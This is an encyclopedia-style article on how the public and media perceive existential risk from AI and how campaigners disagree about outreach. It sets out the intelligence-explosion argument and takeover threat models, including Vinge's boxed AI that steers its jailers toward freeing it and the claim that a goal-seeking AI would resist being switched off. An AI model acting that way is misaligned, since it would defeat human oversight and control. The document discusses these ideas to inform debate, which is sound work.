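# Public and media perception of existential risk from AI, and the effects of outreach

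## The claim that AI could end humanity, and how reactions to it are measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. The second category includes futures in which people survive but AI systems hold power that nobody can take back. The idea is older than the computer, but according to the Timelines site's *Timeline of AI safety*, discussion before 1950 was almost all fiction. Scientists took it up in the following decades, and it reached a mass public only after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Experts disagree about whether the danger is real, and people who think it is disagree about whether and how to tell the public.

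In this dispute, *superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not want. A system has a goal in this sense if its actions tend to bring about a particular outcome, whether or not it wants anything. For example, a chess program has the goal of winning because its moves tend to lead to a win.

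An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described it as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, distinguished it from an economic boom using the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy staffed by software copies of human brains. Hanson calculated that such an economy might double in size every few months, but nothing in his model is smarter than a person.

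### The argument in five steps

The usual argument for existential risk from AI involves an intelligence explosion. Its defenders word it in many ways, but it consists of five claims.

1. AI becomes able to do AI research.
2. It builds successors that are better at AI research than it is.
3. The gains compound instead of fading, so capability soon passes far beyond the human level.
4. The resulting system's goals are not ours.
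5. That system is able to overpower humanity, and does.

The conclusion depends on all five steps, so someone who rejects any one of them can reject the argument, or at least this version of it.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave a short argument for steps one and two. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (written in 1965, published in 1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can. The definition is stronger than the argument needs, because a system that was superb at AI research but bad at poetry would be enough.

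Step four, about goals, does not depend on the earlier steps. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the people most identified with the warnings, likewise wrote that a very fast takeoff is not bound to be either bad or good. In his view, the outcome depends on the AI's goals, which may depend on whether its programmers have solved the problem of making those goals friendly.

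In 1951 Turing already expected machines "to take control" at some stage, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that keeping such a machine locked up would not work. He asked his audience to imagine being shut in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" to give the jailers that happened to lead to freedom. He thought building strict rules into the machine would not help much either, because the rules would make it less able and competitors would build a version without them.

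The question in step four is whether a machine would want to get out, as Vinge's prisoner does. Yudkowsky supplied a partial answer. If an engineer pushes a neutron-absorbing rod into a pile of uranium bricks, the bricks do not push it back out. But a system that is good at reaching its goals tries to get around obstacles, and people who try to switch it off are an obstacle to most goals. On this account, the machine would not need malice or a desire for freedom to resist them.

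### Why compounding decides so much

Step three is the one with arithmetic in it. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total time is

$$12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 24 \text{ months.}$$

If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. The first five are finished after 23 and a quarter months, and the tenth takes about 17 hours. If each generation instead takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the last, the total is $12/(1-r)$ months whenever $r$ is less than one. At $r = 0.9$, that is ten years rather than two. If each generation takes at least as long as the last, there is no explosion, because the total time grows without limit. Ten generations then need at least ten years, and a hundred need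 at least a century.

No real process can keep halving forever, because chips and experiments take time, so the argument depends on how far the systems get before the halving stops. The size of the gains matters too. If the first successor is 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, then endless generations add up to an improvement of about 21 percent, however fast they arrive. In step three, "fading" refers to gains that shrink in this way.

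Yudkowsky explained the question using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction grew or died away depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is below one, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy. He wanted an equivalent number for intelligence that would measure how much further improvement a given improvement produces, and he set out three possible answers.

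If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in performance, and the easy discoveries are made first, so a million artificial geniuses might achieve little more than one would. If k is slightly above one, the result is "combustion", in which AI speeds up economic growth gradually, much as earlier inventions did, and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

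The "explosion" requires a k well above one, with returns that arrive quickly. The argument for it is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken for the stage before, and that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky favoured this answer, but he called his own summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified" and published the question as an open problem. All three answers rely on comparisons with other things that grow, and in 2013 nobody had an AI system on which to test them.

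### What a survey can measure

Most people have never worked through these steps, and surveys rarely take them through the argument. Pollsters measure several other things, which reports often fail to distinguish. *Awareness* is whether people name AI as a possible cause of extinction without being prompted. *Concern* is how worried they say they are when asked directly. A *probability estimate* is the chance they give of AI causing extinction, usually as a percentage and by some date. *Salience* is how high they rank the issue against others when setting priorities or voting. *Support for policy* is whether they favour a particular measure, such as a ban or a licensing law.

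A hypothetical nurse called Dana answers a long telephone poll. The interviewer first asks what might one day wipe out the human race. Dana says nuclear war and, after some thought, a pandemic. She doesn't mention AI, so her answer shows no awareness of AI risk. Later he asks how worried she is that AI could end humanity, and she says "very worried". She means it, although this may be the first time she has considered the matter. Asked for a probability within the next century, she says 2 percent. Her answers are consistent, because 2 percent is a large chance of everyone dying. (Another respondent might say 50 percent and mean only that he has no idea.) Dana then ranks AI ninth among ten issues that will decide her vote, far below hospitals and rents. Finally, she supports a law against building superintelligence, which is easy to do because agreeing requires nothing of her and the interviewer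 has not mentioned any drawback.

A campaigner could truthfully say that Dana is very worried and favours a ban, and a sceptic that she had never thought about the subject until a stranger raised it and that it won't affect her vote. An AI engineer might give the opposite answers, naming AI at once but putting the chance that it ends humanity at one in a thousand and opposing every proposed law.

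Dana's first answer came from an *open question*, which respondents answer in their own words. Her other answers came from *closed questions*, which respondents answer by choosing from a list or a scale. (Pollsters can also ask for a probability as a free number, but the question still names the danger.) Closed answers are easy to count and to compare from year to year, but the list can suggest an idea the respondent did not already have. Open questions avoid this, but their answers take longer to code, and they miss dangers that a person takes seriously but does not think of during the call. The order of questions also matters. If the interviewer had asked about AI first, Dana might well have named it when he asked what could wipe out humanity, and her answer would no longer have measured awareness.

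Journalists and campaigners also shape reactions by *framing*, which means selecting and stressing some aspects of a subject so that readers see it in a particular way. A framed story can still be accurate. The BBC headlined one article *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Hawking gave the warning when asked about the new version of his speech system. He also said that the simple AI of the day had proved very useful, and the reporter quoted a chatbot designer who expected people to remain in charge for "a decently long time". An equally accurate story could have focused on the speech system.

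### From a letter in New Zealand to the extinction statement

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name "Cellarius", published *Darwin Among the Machines* (The Press, 1863) as a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler argued that people were breeding their own successors by improving machines year by year, as natural selection improves animals. People would eventually be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans. He thought the machines would treat people kindly rather than wipe them out, because they could not reproduce or repair themselves without human help. He still called for "war to the death" against them. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he also wrote that humanity would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". Butler's version lacks the first two of the five steps because people do the improving.

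Good's 1965 paper supplied them, along with the phrase "intelligence explosion", but he did not write it as a warning. He opened by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In his best-known sentence, he calls that machine the last invention people will ever have to make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The documentary maker James Barrat observed in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI risk, that people who quote the passage often omit this condition. Yudkowsky omitted it in 2013, although Vinge had included it twenty years earlier. Barrat also found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 for an award ceremony, where it was not read aloud. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening line should now read "extinction", because international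 competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

Vinge presented his 1993 paper at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed human extinction as one possible result. He doubted that even terrified governments could prevent superhuman intelligence, since any country that banned the work would only ensure that another built it first.

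The subject reached a much wider readership in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of devices at the scale of molecules. All three frightened him because their products could copy themselves. He also quoted at length a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In it, people hand over decisions to machines one after another because the machines make better ones, until "turning them off would amount to suicide". This loss of control requires neither a seizure of power by machines nor an intelligence explosion, so a reader who rejects step three can still worry about it.

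In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the subject, and two celebrities brought the worry into the general news. One was Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He recommended Bostrom's book in August (City A.M., *Elon Musk*). On 24 October he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" when answering an audience question at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). Most headlines featured another of his remarks, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported that remark and his call for international regulation.

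Hawking's interview followed on 2 December. Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, likened his scenario to the *Terminator* films. Hawking had given a fair part of the argument, saying that AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and that slowly evolving humans could not compete. This covers accelerating self-improvement and human defeat, but not the AI's goals. Musk's demon comparison conveys the loss of control without explaining how it would happen.

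Publicity peaked again in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to step in if the laboratories would not. It is dated 22 March, though *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023), published by the Quebec AI institute Mila, gave 29 March as the day Mila's director signed. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The letter listed loss of control of civilisation alongside propaganda and the automation of jobs, so a reader could support the pause without believing any of the five steps.

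On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about AI that addressed only the risk of extinction. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of computing's Turing Award, among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories.

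On the page for the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers said that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. They did not explain how AI could end humanity, so anyone persuaded by reading the one-sentence statement was relying on the standing of its signatories.

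## Three views among people who think the risk is real: warn everyone, persuade institutions first, or start from familiar harms

People who accept the argument for existential risk disagree about *outreach*, meaning deliberate efforts to inform or persuade people outside the field. Some want to tell as many people as possible, plainly, that AI may kill them. Others want to convince scientists and officials first, because they expect a mass audience to hear a garbled version of the idea and some people to turn against it. A third group would rather talk about *present harms*, the harms from AI that people already feel or see close at hand, such as lost jobs and children who grow attached to chatbots. They hope concern about these will build support for regulation. Much of the dispute is about how ordinary people react to bad news.

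### Telling everyone plainly

In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved its main effort from technical research to policy and communications. On 29 May it published a communications strategy (MIRI, 2024) aimed at persuading the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) worldwide. MIRI adds in a footnote that it would be tragic if humanity never built machines smarter than people, but it wants humanity to wait until it knows how to do so safely.

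The case runs roughly like this:

1. Only governments can stop companies from building superintelligence, and anything less than stopping them will fail.
2. Governments will do so only if officials grasp that superintelligence would kill everyone, and elected officials listen to voters.
3. Softened warnings lead to measures that are too weak.
4. So campaigners should give officials and voters the whole warning in plain words.

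In principle, AI companies could agree to stop. Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that some protesters ask the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if everyone else pauses too. But a company that keeps such a promise loses badly to one that breaks it, so somebody has to check that companies comply, and it is hard to think of anyone but governments who could.

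MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they turn to, especially those with a background in national security. It also wants the public on its side, because politicians like to please their constituents. And it wants to keep talking to very technical readers, because they are the ones who can test its arguments.

The claim about softened warnings depends on whether partial measures can reduce the risk. MIRI fears that political bargaining would weaken a bill meant to prevent human extinction until it was useless. That fear is reasonable if only the full measure would work. But suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and thinks compulsory inspections would lower it to 9. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 80 million lives on average, so she should accept the inspections. MIRI believes that nothing less than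 a worldwide shutdown will prevent disaster, so it has little reason to bargain.

Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic. They recommended staying within the *Overton window*, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme, and building up credibility instead of risking it by sounding strange. MIRI refused, answering that plenty of organisations already work this way, that audiences "know when they're being manipulated", and that nobody takes drastic action on a mild warning. It also accused many people at the diplomatic organisations of agreeing with MIRI in private but giving the public a "watered-down version". MIRI accepted that bluntness might bring it fewer invitations for a while, and conceded that it has trouble measuring the effect of its various channels.

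The strategy included a short book for general readers, with a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. MIRI decided against organising protests or building demonstrations of frightening AI. It thinks that by the time anyone could demonstrate the abilities that worry it most, it would be too late. MIRI therefore relies mainly on argument, which is a problem if most people don't respond to this argument.

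Other groups do some of what MIRI leaves out. The founder of the American branch of PauseAI, an activist group, spoke at a protest in San Francisco in March 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory, based in the Netherlands, tries to inform the public debate. ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays YouTube creators to cover the subject. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, describes a "massive awareness gap with the public" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

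Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, now runs the non-profit Palisade Research. At an event for content creators in Berkeley, which the same newspaper covered, he said he had learned to talk about extinction by starting conversations with strangers in bars, airports and taxis. Terms such as "recursive self-improvement" meant nothing to them. "I think we might all die" worked much better, and people swore and asked to hear more. This is some evidence that people will listen to a blunt warning. But strangers in a bar have time to talk, and Ladish did not report what any of them did afterward.

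Those who prefer to work through institutions think blunt public warnings waste advantages the AI safety community already has. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy whose views Transformer reports, believes the community's two main assets are the credibility of its experts and the vague support that most people already give to regulation. He thinks a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

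Some people also fear violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Chris Lehane, an executive at OpenAI, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", a usually hostile word for people who think AI is likely to destroy humanity.

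One suspect's case is not enough to show that warnings lead to violence. Transformer's article points to the climate movement, which has said for decades that the stakes are existential without setting off the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. Still, a campaigner who tells millions of people that a few companies are about to kill their children should expect some of them to draw conclusions she would hate.

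Supporters of starting from present harms object that plain warnings don't move enough people. The March protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, in a city where protests are common. They also dispute MIRI's claim that governments will pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand the danger of extinction. They argue that a ban on new data centres would slow AI development just as much if its backers cared only about their electricity bills.

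### Persuading experts and officials first

The preference for institutions came partly from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. The movement supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety research. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of its main organisations, was turning away from the mass media, and *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) explained why. Fidelity here means how accurately an idea is copied. Vaughan compared the spread of an idea to the game in which children whisper a message along a line and it comes out garbled. Ideas with many connected parts are distorted most, because there is more to lose at each retelling.

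Vaughan judged ways of communicating by how many ideas they can convey, how much depth they allow for each, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether the speaker can notice and correct misunderstandings. A political quarrel on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation in person does well on all four. Books and podcasts fall in between.

The main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. A philosopher in the movement explained the idea with all its qualifications in a 15-page paper, but newspapers ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

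Vaughan's worry, though not about AI, applies to an argument that needs all five of its steps. If a journalist drops the step about goals, readers won't see why a clever machine would kill anyone, and many will imagine a robot that hates people.

A garbled idea may be worse than an unknown one because people who dislike what they first hear may not listen again. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, distinguished publicity, which makes a movement better known, from advocacy, which makes people think better of it. He argued that a movement may be wise to put advocacy first to avoid hostility. Publicity without goodwill can bring in supporters quickly and still reduce the number who will ever join.

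Some made-up numbers show how this works. Take a town of 1,000 people. Patient campaigners can talk properly to 20 of them a year and win over 40 percent, which is 8 people. Impatient campaigners begin with a newspaper headline that wins over 50 people at once and puts off half of the rest for good. After that, half the people they approach refuse to listen, so their conversations win over only 4 a year. After $t$ years the patient campaigners have $8t$ supporters and the impatient ones have

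$$50 + 4t.$$

The patient campaigners catch up after twelve and a half years, and they lead by 400 supporters to 240 once everyone in town has had a conversation. But if superintelligence arrives in five years, the impatient campaigners will have 70 supporters by then and the patient ones 40. Patience therefore looks best to people who think there is plenty of time, and many who warn about AI don't believe that.

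Publicity might also make AI risk a partisan issue, and many people would then oppose any measure because of who supports it. Merve Hickok heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability in AI. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money pouring into rival camps has already polarised the field, with policymakers either embracing AI safety or, like the Trump administration, pushing back against it.

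There is also evidence on the other side. The right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both endorsed a recent declaration of AI priorities, including "Keeping Humans In Charge". Avoiding publicity also did not protect effective altruists from political hostility. A former Biden administration official said that people in Silicon Valley see them as one step to the right of the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

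Another argument for discretion is that warnings recruit people to build the technology. A warning that AI could soon be powerful enough to end humanity implies that it could soon be extremely powerful. Some listeners will hear only that part, and others will decide to build it first and more carefully. Altman, the usual example, credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to *The end is nigh*, Alton's article in *The Spectator*. According to Transformer's article, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also helped motivate the company's founding. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes Yudkowsky's influence on the early AI investments of Thiel, a technology investor. Yudkowsky also helped connect Thiel with the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

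So talk of superintelligence probably helped start two of the leading laboratories, but this is rather weak evidence against warning the public. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind by introducing its founders to a rich man, which is the kind of private contact between influential people that the discreet strategy relies on. Hagey also records that Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast who wanted superintelligence to arrive sooner, so its promise may have attracted investors more than the warning did. Altman's remark is his own account of his motives, and nobody can know whether he would have started an AI company without Yudkowsky.

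Bostrom's 2014 bestseller fits the theory better, because anyone could buy it. But the laboratories now exist and have no trouble finding recruits, so the remaining worry is mostly that governments might hear that superintelligence is possible and race to get it first.

The discreet strategy also requires experts who are willing to listen. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, tested this over many years. He also runs Evitable, a non-profit that tries to help society confront the risks of AI. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026), he calls all other efforts at resilience meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

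Krueger's memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, begins before he arrived in Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, were looking forward to it, or had never really thought about it. The last turned out to be true of most of them. Over drinks, a colleague asked what would happen after superhuman AI, and everyone looked at Krueger as if he were crazy when he said it would "eat the earth".

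After Bostrom's book came out, newspapers and broadcasters discussed simplified versions of its argument, which by Krueger's account annoyed virtually every AI researcher. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, said that people "read too much science fiction". Bengio went on Canadian radio to play down the worry and sent the interview to the laboratory's mailing list, with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first big open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger also remembers Bengio arguing around then that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent.

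In his email, Krueger took the opposite position to Vaughan's later one. He wrote that some distortion in the press was inevitable and "a small price to pay" for making people aware of AI and its risks. His memoir contains evidence for both positions. Garbled coverage antagonised the experts, as Vaughan's model would predict. But Krueger thinks they would otherwise have ignored the subject, and that they discussed it only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public.

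The email thread had most of what Vaughan wanted from a means of communication. The participants had room for detail, could correct each other, and already knew and respected one another. The thread did not persuade Bengio at the time, but in 2023 he signed the extinction statement, which Krueger says he himself initiated. Krueger is telling a story in which he was right, and he may be unkind to the people who disagreed with him, but he reprints what he wrote at the time.

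For about a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy people in technology spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money helped place people in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the American government. According to Transformer's article, this approach isn't working, and industry lobbyists and populist politicians have filled the space experts left. One network of political funds that favours the AI industry has reported raising more than $75 million.

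Some insiders agree. In a survey of 17 prominent people in AI safety about their community's mistakes, the biggest complaints were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. One of them, the researcher Daniel Filan, said by way of comparison that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

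In *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, a reply to Vaughan, a campaigner with more than six years' experience of social media accepts that Twitter is a poor place for complicated ideas but doesn't think this is a reason for people who understand those ideas to stay away. If they do, others will describe the ideas for them, and strangers will meet an "almost you", a partly accurate and partly misleading version of them. Leicht describes a similar problem, a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution.

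### Starting from present harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, share MIRI's fear of extinction and its belief that public pressure moves governments, but they disagree with MIRI about the message. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who turned to AI safety. They care most about salience, or how high voters rank an issue. They argue that when voters rank an issue low, officials and interest groups settle it among themselves, and the technology companies have a powerful lobby. Campaigners therefore need a subject that voters will rank high. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that human psychology prevents extinction from being that subject, but that jobs and children can be, and that anger about them would create demand for rules that also reduce the larger danger.

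The paper puts fear of death first among the psychological obstacles. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and by playing down or avoiding the reminder. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention but then leads most of them to dismiss the message. The paper suggests that people in AI safety find this hard to believe because they belong to the minority whom such warnings did move.

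Some of the paper's own examples seem to contradict this. It lists *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the productions that mobilised the public, and few films remind viewers of death more forcefully. Trippenbach and colleagues reply in a footnote that audiences in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many people still remembered the Second World War. That explains why nuclear war did not seem abstract to them, but not why they kept watching. The paper's best example of an AI story that roused people, the news coverage in August 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots, is also about death. Perhaps the strangeness of extinction by AI, rather than the thought of dying, puts people off.

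The paper also blames people's tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that the length of these tasks doubles every four months. Someone who assumes linear growth adds an hour each time and expects 13-hour tasks after four years. Twelve doublings actually give $2^{12}$, or 4,096 hours, about two years of full-time work. The bias affects even highly educated people who know about it, so most readers find an account of an intelligence explosion unrealistic and easy to dismiss. This is a good reason to expect trouble with step three of the argument. It is less of a reason to stop warning about extinction altogether, because the gradual handover of decisions to machines, which frightened Bill Joy in 2000, involves no explosion.

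Finally, extinction by AI has no connection to anyone's own life. Nobody has experienced being "disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines", in the paper's words, whereas harms to teenagers could affect many people's own children. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when it relates to themselves, which they call the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues stretch this finding somewhat, since people can remember a warning without acting on it.

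They support the theory with surveys, including a test on 1,063 Americans in which messages about existential risk scored lowest. Both Transformer and The Philadelphia Inquirer cite the Seismic Foundation's finding that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI. All of this evidence comes from one organisation, which also recommends the strategy that its results favour, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

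A harder test of the theory came in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, spread across the internet. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. Many people can evidently pay attention to extinction for a week, but Trippenbach and colleagues had predicted that people would notice a bold warning and then dismiss it. The panic is evidence against their theory only if people stay worried and act on it.

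Transformer's case for a broader coalition is more political than psychological. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, says the people an injustice affects most "are going to fight the hardest". In his view, the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these issues symptoms of a disease, which is that a few investors and executives are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody. He thinks people who fear extinction started from a different concern but are worried about the same disease.

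John Sherman, a former television producer who took up the cause after reading a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, is mainly concerned about extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach the subject. He tells those who refuse that they are stuck. He gives the example of a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a developer is building a data centre behind the local school. His teenager uses ChatGPT for unknown purposes, and another child wants to leave college and work in construction. Sherman says AI safety advocates should run "full speed ahead" towards all of these people.

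Starting from present harms doesn't guarantee a milder tone. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

A more serious objection is that starting from familiar harms misleads people about the speaker's motives. Suppose a campaigner who is worried about extinction visits the father in Ohio and talks only about the data centre. He signs her petition, then feels used when he learns why she came. MIRI's remark about audiences who notice manipulation applies here, as does its complaint about organisations that say one thing in private and another in public. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, made a similar point about the whole field in the survey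 of 17 insiders. He said outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust people's stated motives, especially when those motives lead to the same results as a deliberate pursuit of power.

How strong the objection is depends on the campaigner. Many people who campaign about jobs or children care about those issues and are hiding nothing. Someone who worries about both data centres and extinction may reasonably begin with whichever her listener has noticed. She starts to deceive him when she keeps quiet about extinction because she thinks he would withdraw his support if he knew it worried her. She could easily avoid this by mentioning both, as Sherman did when he spoke to Transformer, but mentioning extinction may still put some listeners off, which is the problem the strategy was meant to solve.

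Leicht objects instead that a coalition for everything will end up dropping existential risk. He also doubts that the demands that rally a crowd make good policy, and gives child-safety laws and bans on data centres as examples. A law that makes chatbots safer for teenagers leaves companies free to train systems as powerful as they like, and the parents who campaigned for it may be satisfied once it passes. MIRI has long warned about this kind of compromise. A ban on data centres would at least limit the computing power available for training, though companies may build elsewhere.

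Transformer's article answers that advocates for existential risk have little to lose, since the issue already ranks last, and that they may need allies to get it into any legislation at all. McCoy adds that Congress will deal with AI in some way, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. MIRI's leaders also seem to see some use in allies. In February 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders, who has spent his career campaigning against billionaires, at MIRI's Berkeley offices.

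### The factual questions

The three camps make different guesses about matters that researchers can at least partly check.

- **How much of the argument survives when journalists, video makers and cartoonists retell it?** Vaughan's case for avoiding mass media depends on heavy losses. If most of the five steps get through, the case is much weaker.
- **Who still needs persuading?** If the public is already more worried than the experts are, campaigners who begin with experts have chosen the more difficult audience.
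- **What do people do after they hear that AI could end humanity?** MIRI expects at least some of them to demand action. Trippenbach and colleagues expect most of them to look away.
- **Does concern about one danger spread to the other?** The coalition strategy needs people who are angry about jobs or children to support measures against extinction as well. Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw concern away from present harms.
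- **Does publicity divide people by party?** If it does, a campaign could make people more concerned and still make it harder to pass a law.
- **How high must AI rank among voters' concerns before officials act?** Both MIRI and the coalition's supporters are relying on public pressure, and a worry that ranks ninth out of ten may exert very little.
- **Do campaigns change opinion at all, or do people mostly react to events?** A new chatbot, a suicide or a researcher's resignation might do more than years of planned outreach, in which case all three camps are arguing over a fairly small effect.

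## Views of people who think the warnings mislead the public

Some critics think the public would understand AI better if it heard much less about extinction. Unlike the people who disagree only about outreach, they don't all accept that AI could kill everyone. Some study discrimination and working conditions, others defend new technology against what they regard as recurring scares, and others belong to the AI industry or its political allies. They often use the same words to make incompatible complaints. For example, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the venture capitalist David Sacks both talk about *regulatory capture*, which means getting the rules written to suit oneself. Gebru thinks AI companies use fear to avoid regulation, while Sacks thinks one of them uses fear to bring about regulation.

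### Critics concerned with present harms

With two others, Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender wrote *Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a much-cited paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. As Gebru recalls in Democracy Now!'s *2026 Right Livelihood Awards Announced in Stockholm* (2026), they warned that readers would imagine a mind behind the text and that the field was putting all its resources into ever larger models.

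The Future of Life Institute cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper in its 2023 letter calling for a pause, and the authors objected. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, blames the harms of AI on the people and companies that deploy it.

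Their main complaint is that extinction is a distraction. The argument goes:

1. AI already harms people, for example through biased decisions and exploitative work.
2. Attention, money and legislators' time are limited.
3. Talk of extinction uses up some of what would otherwise go to those people.
4. So the warnings leave them worse off.

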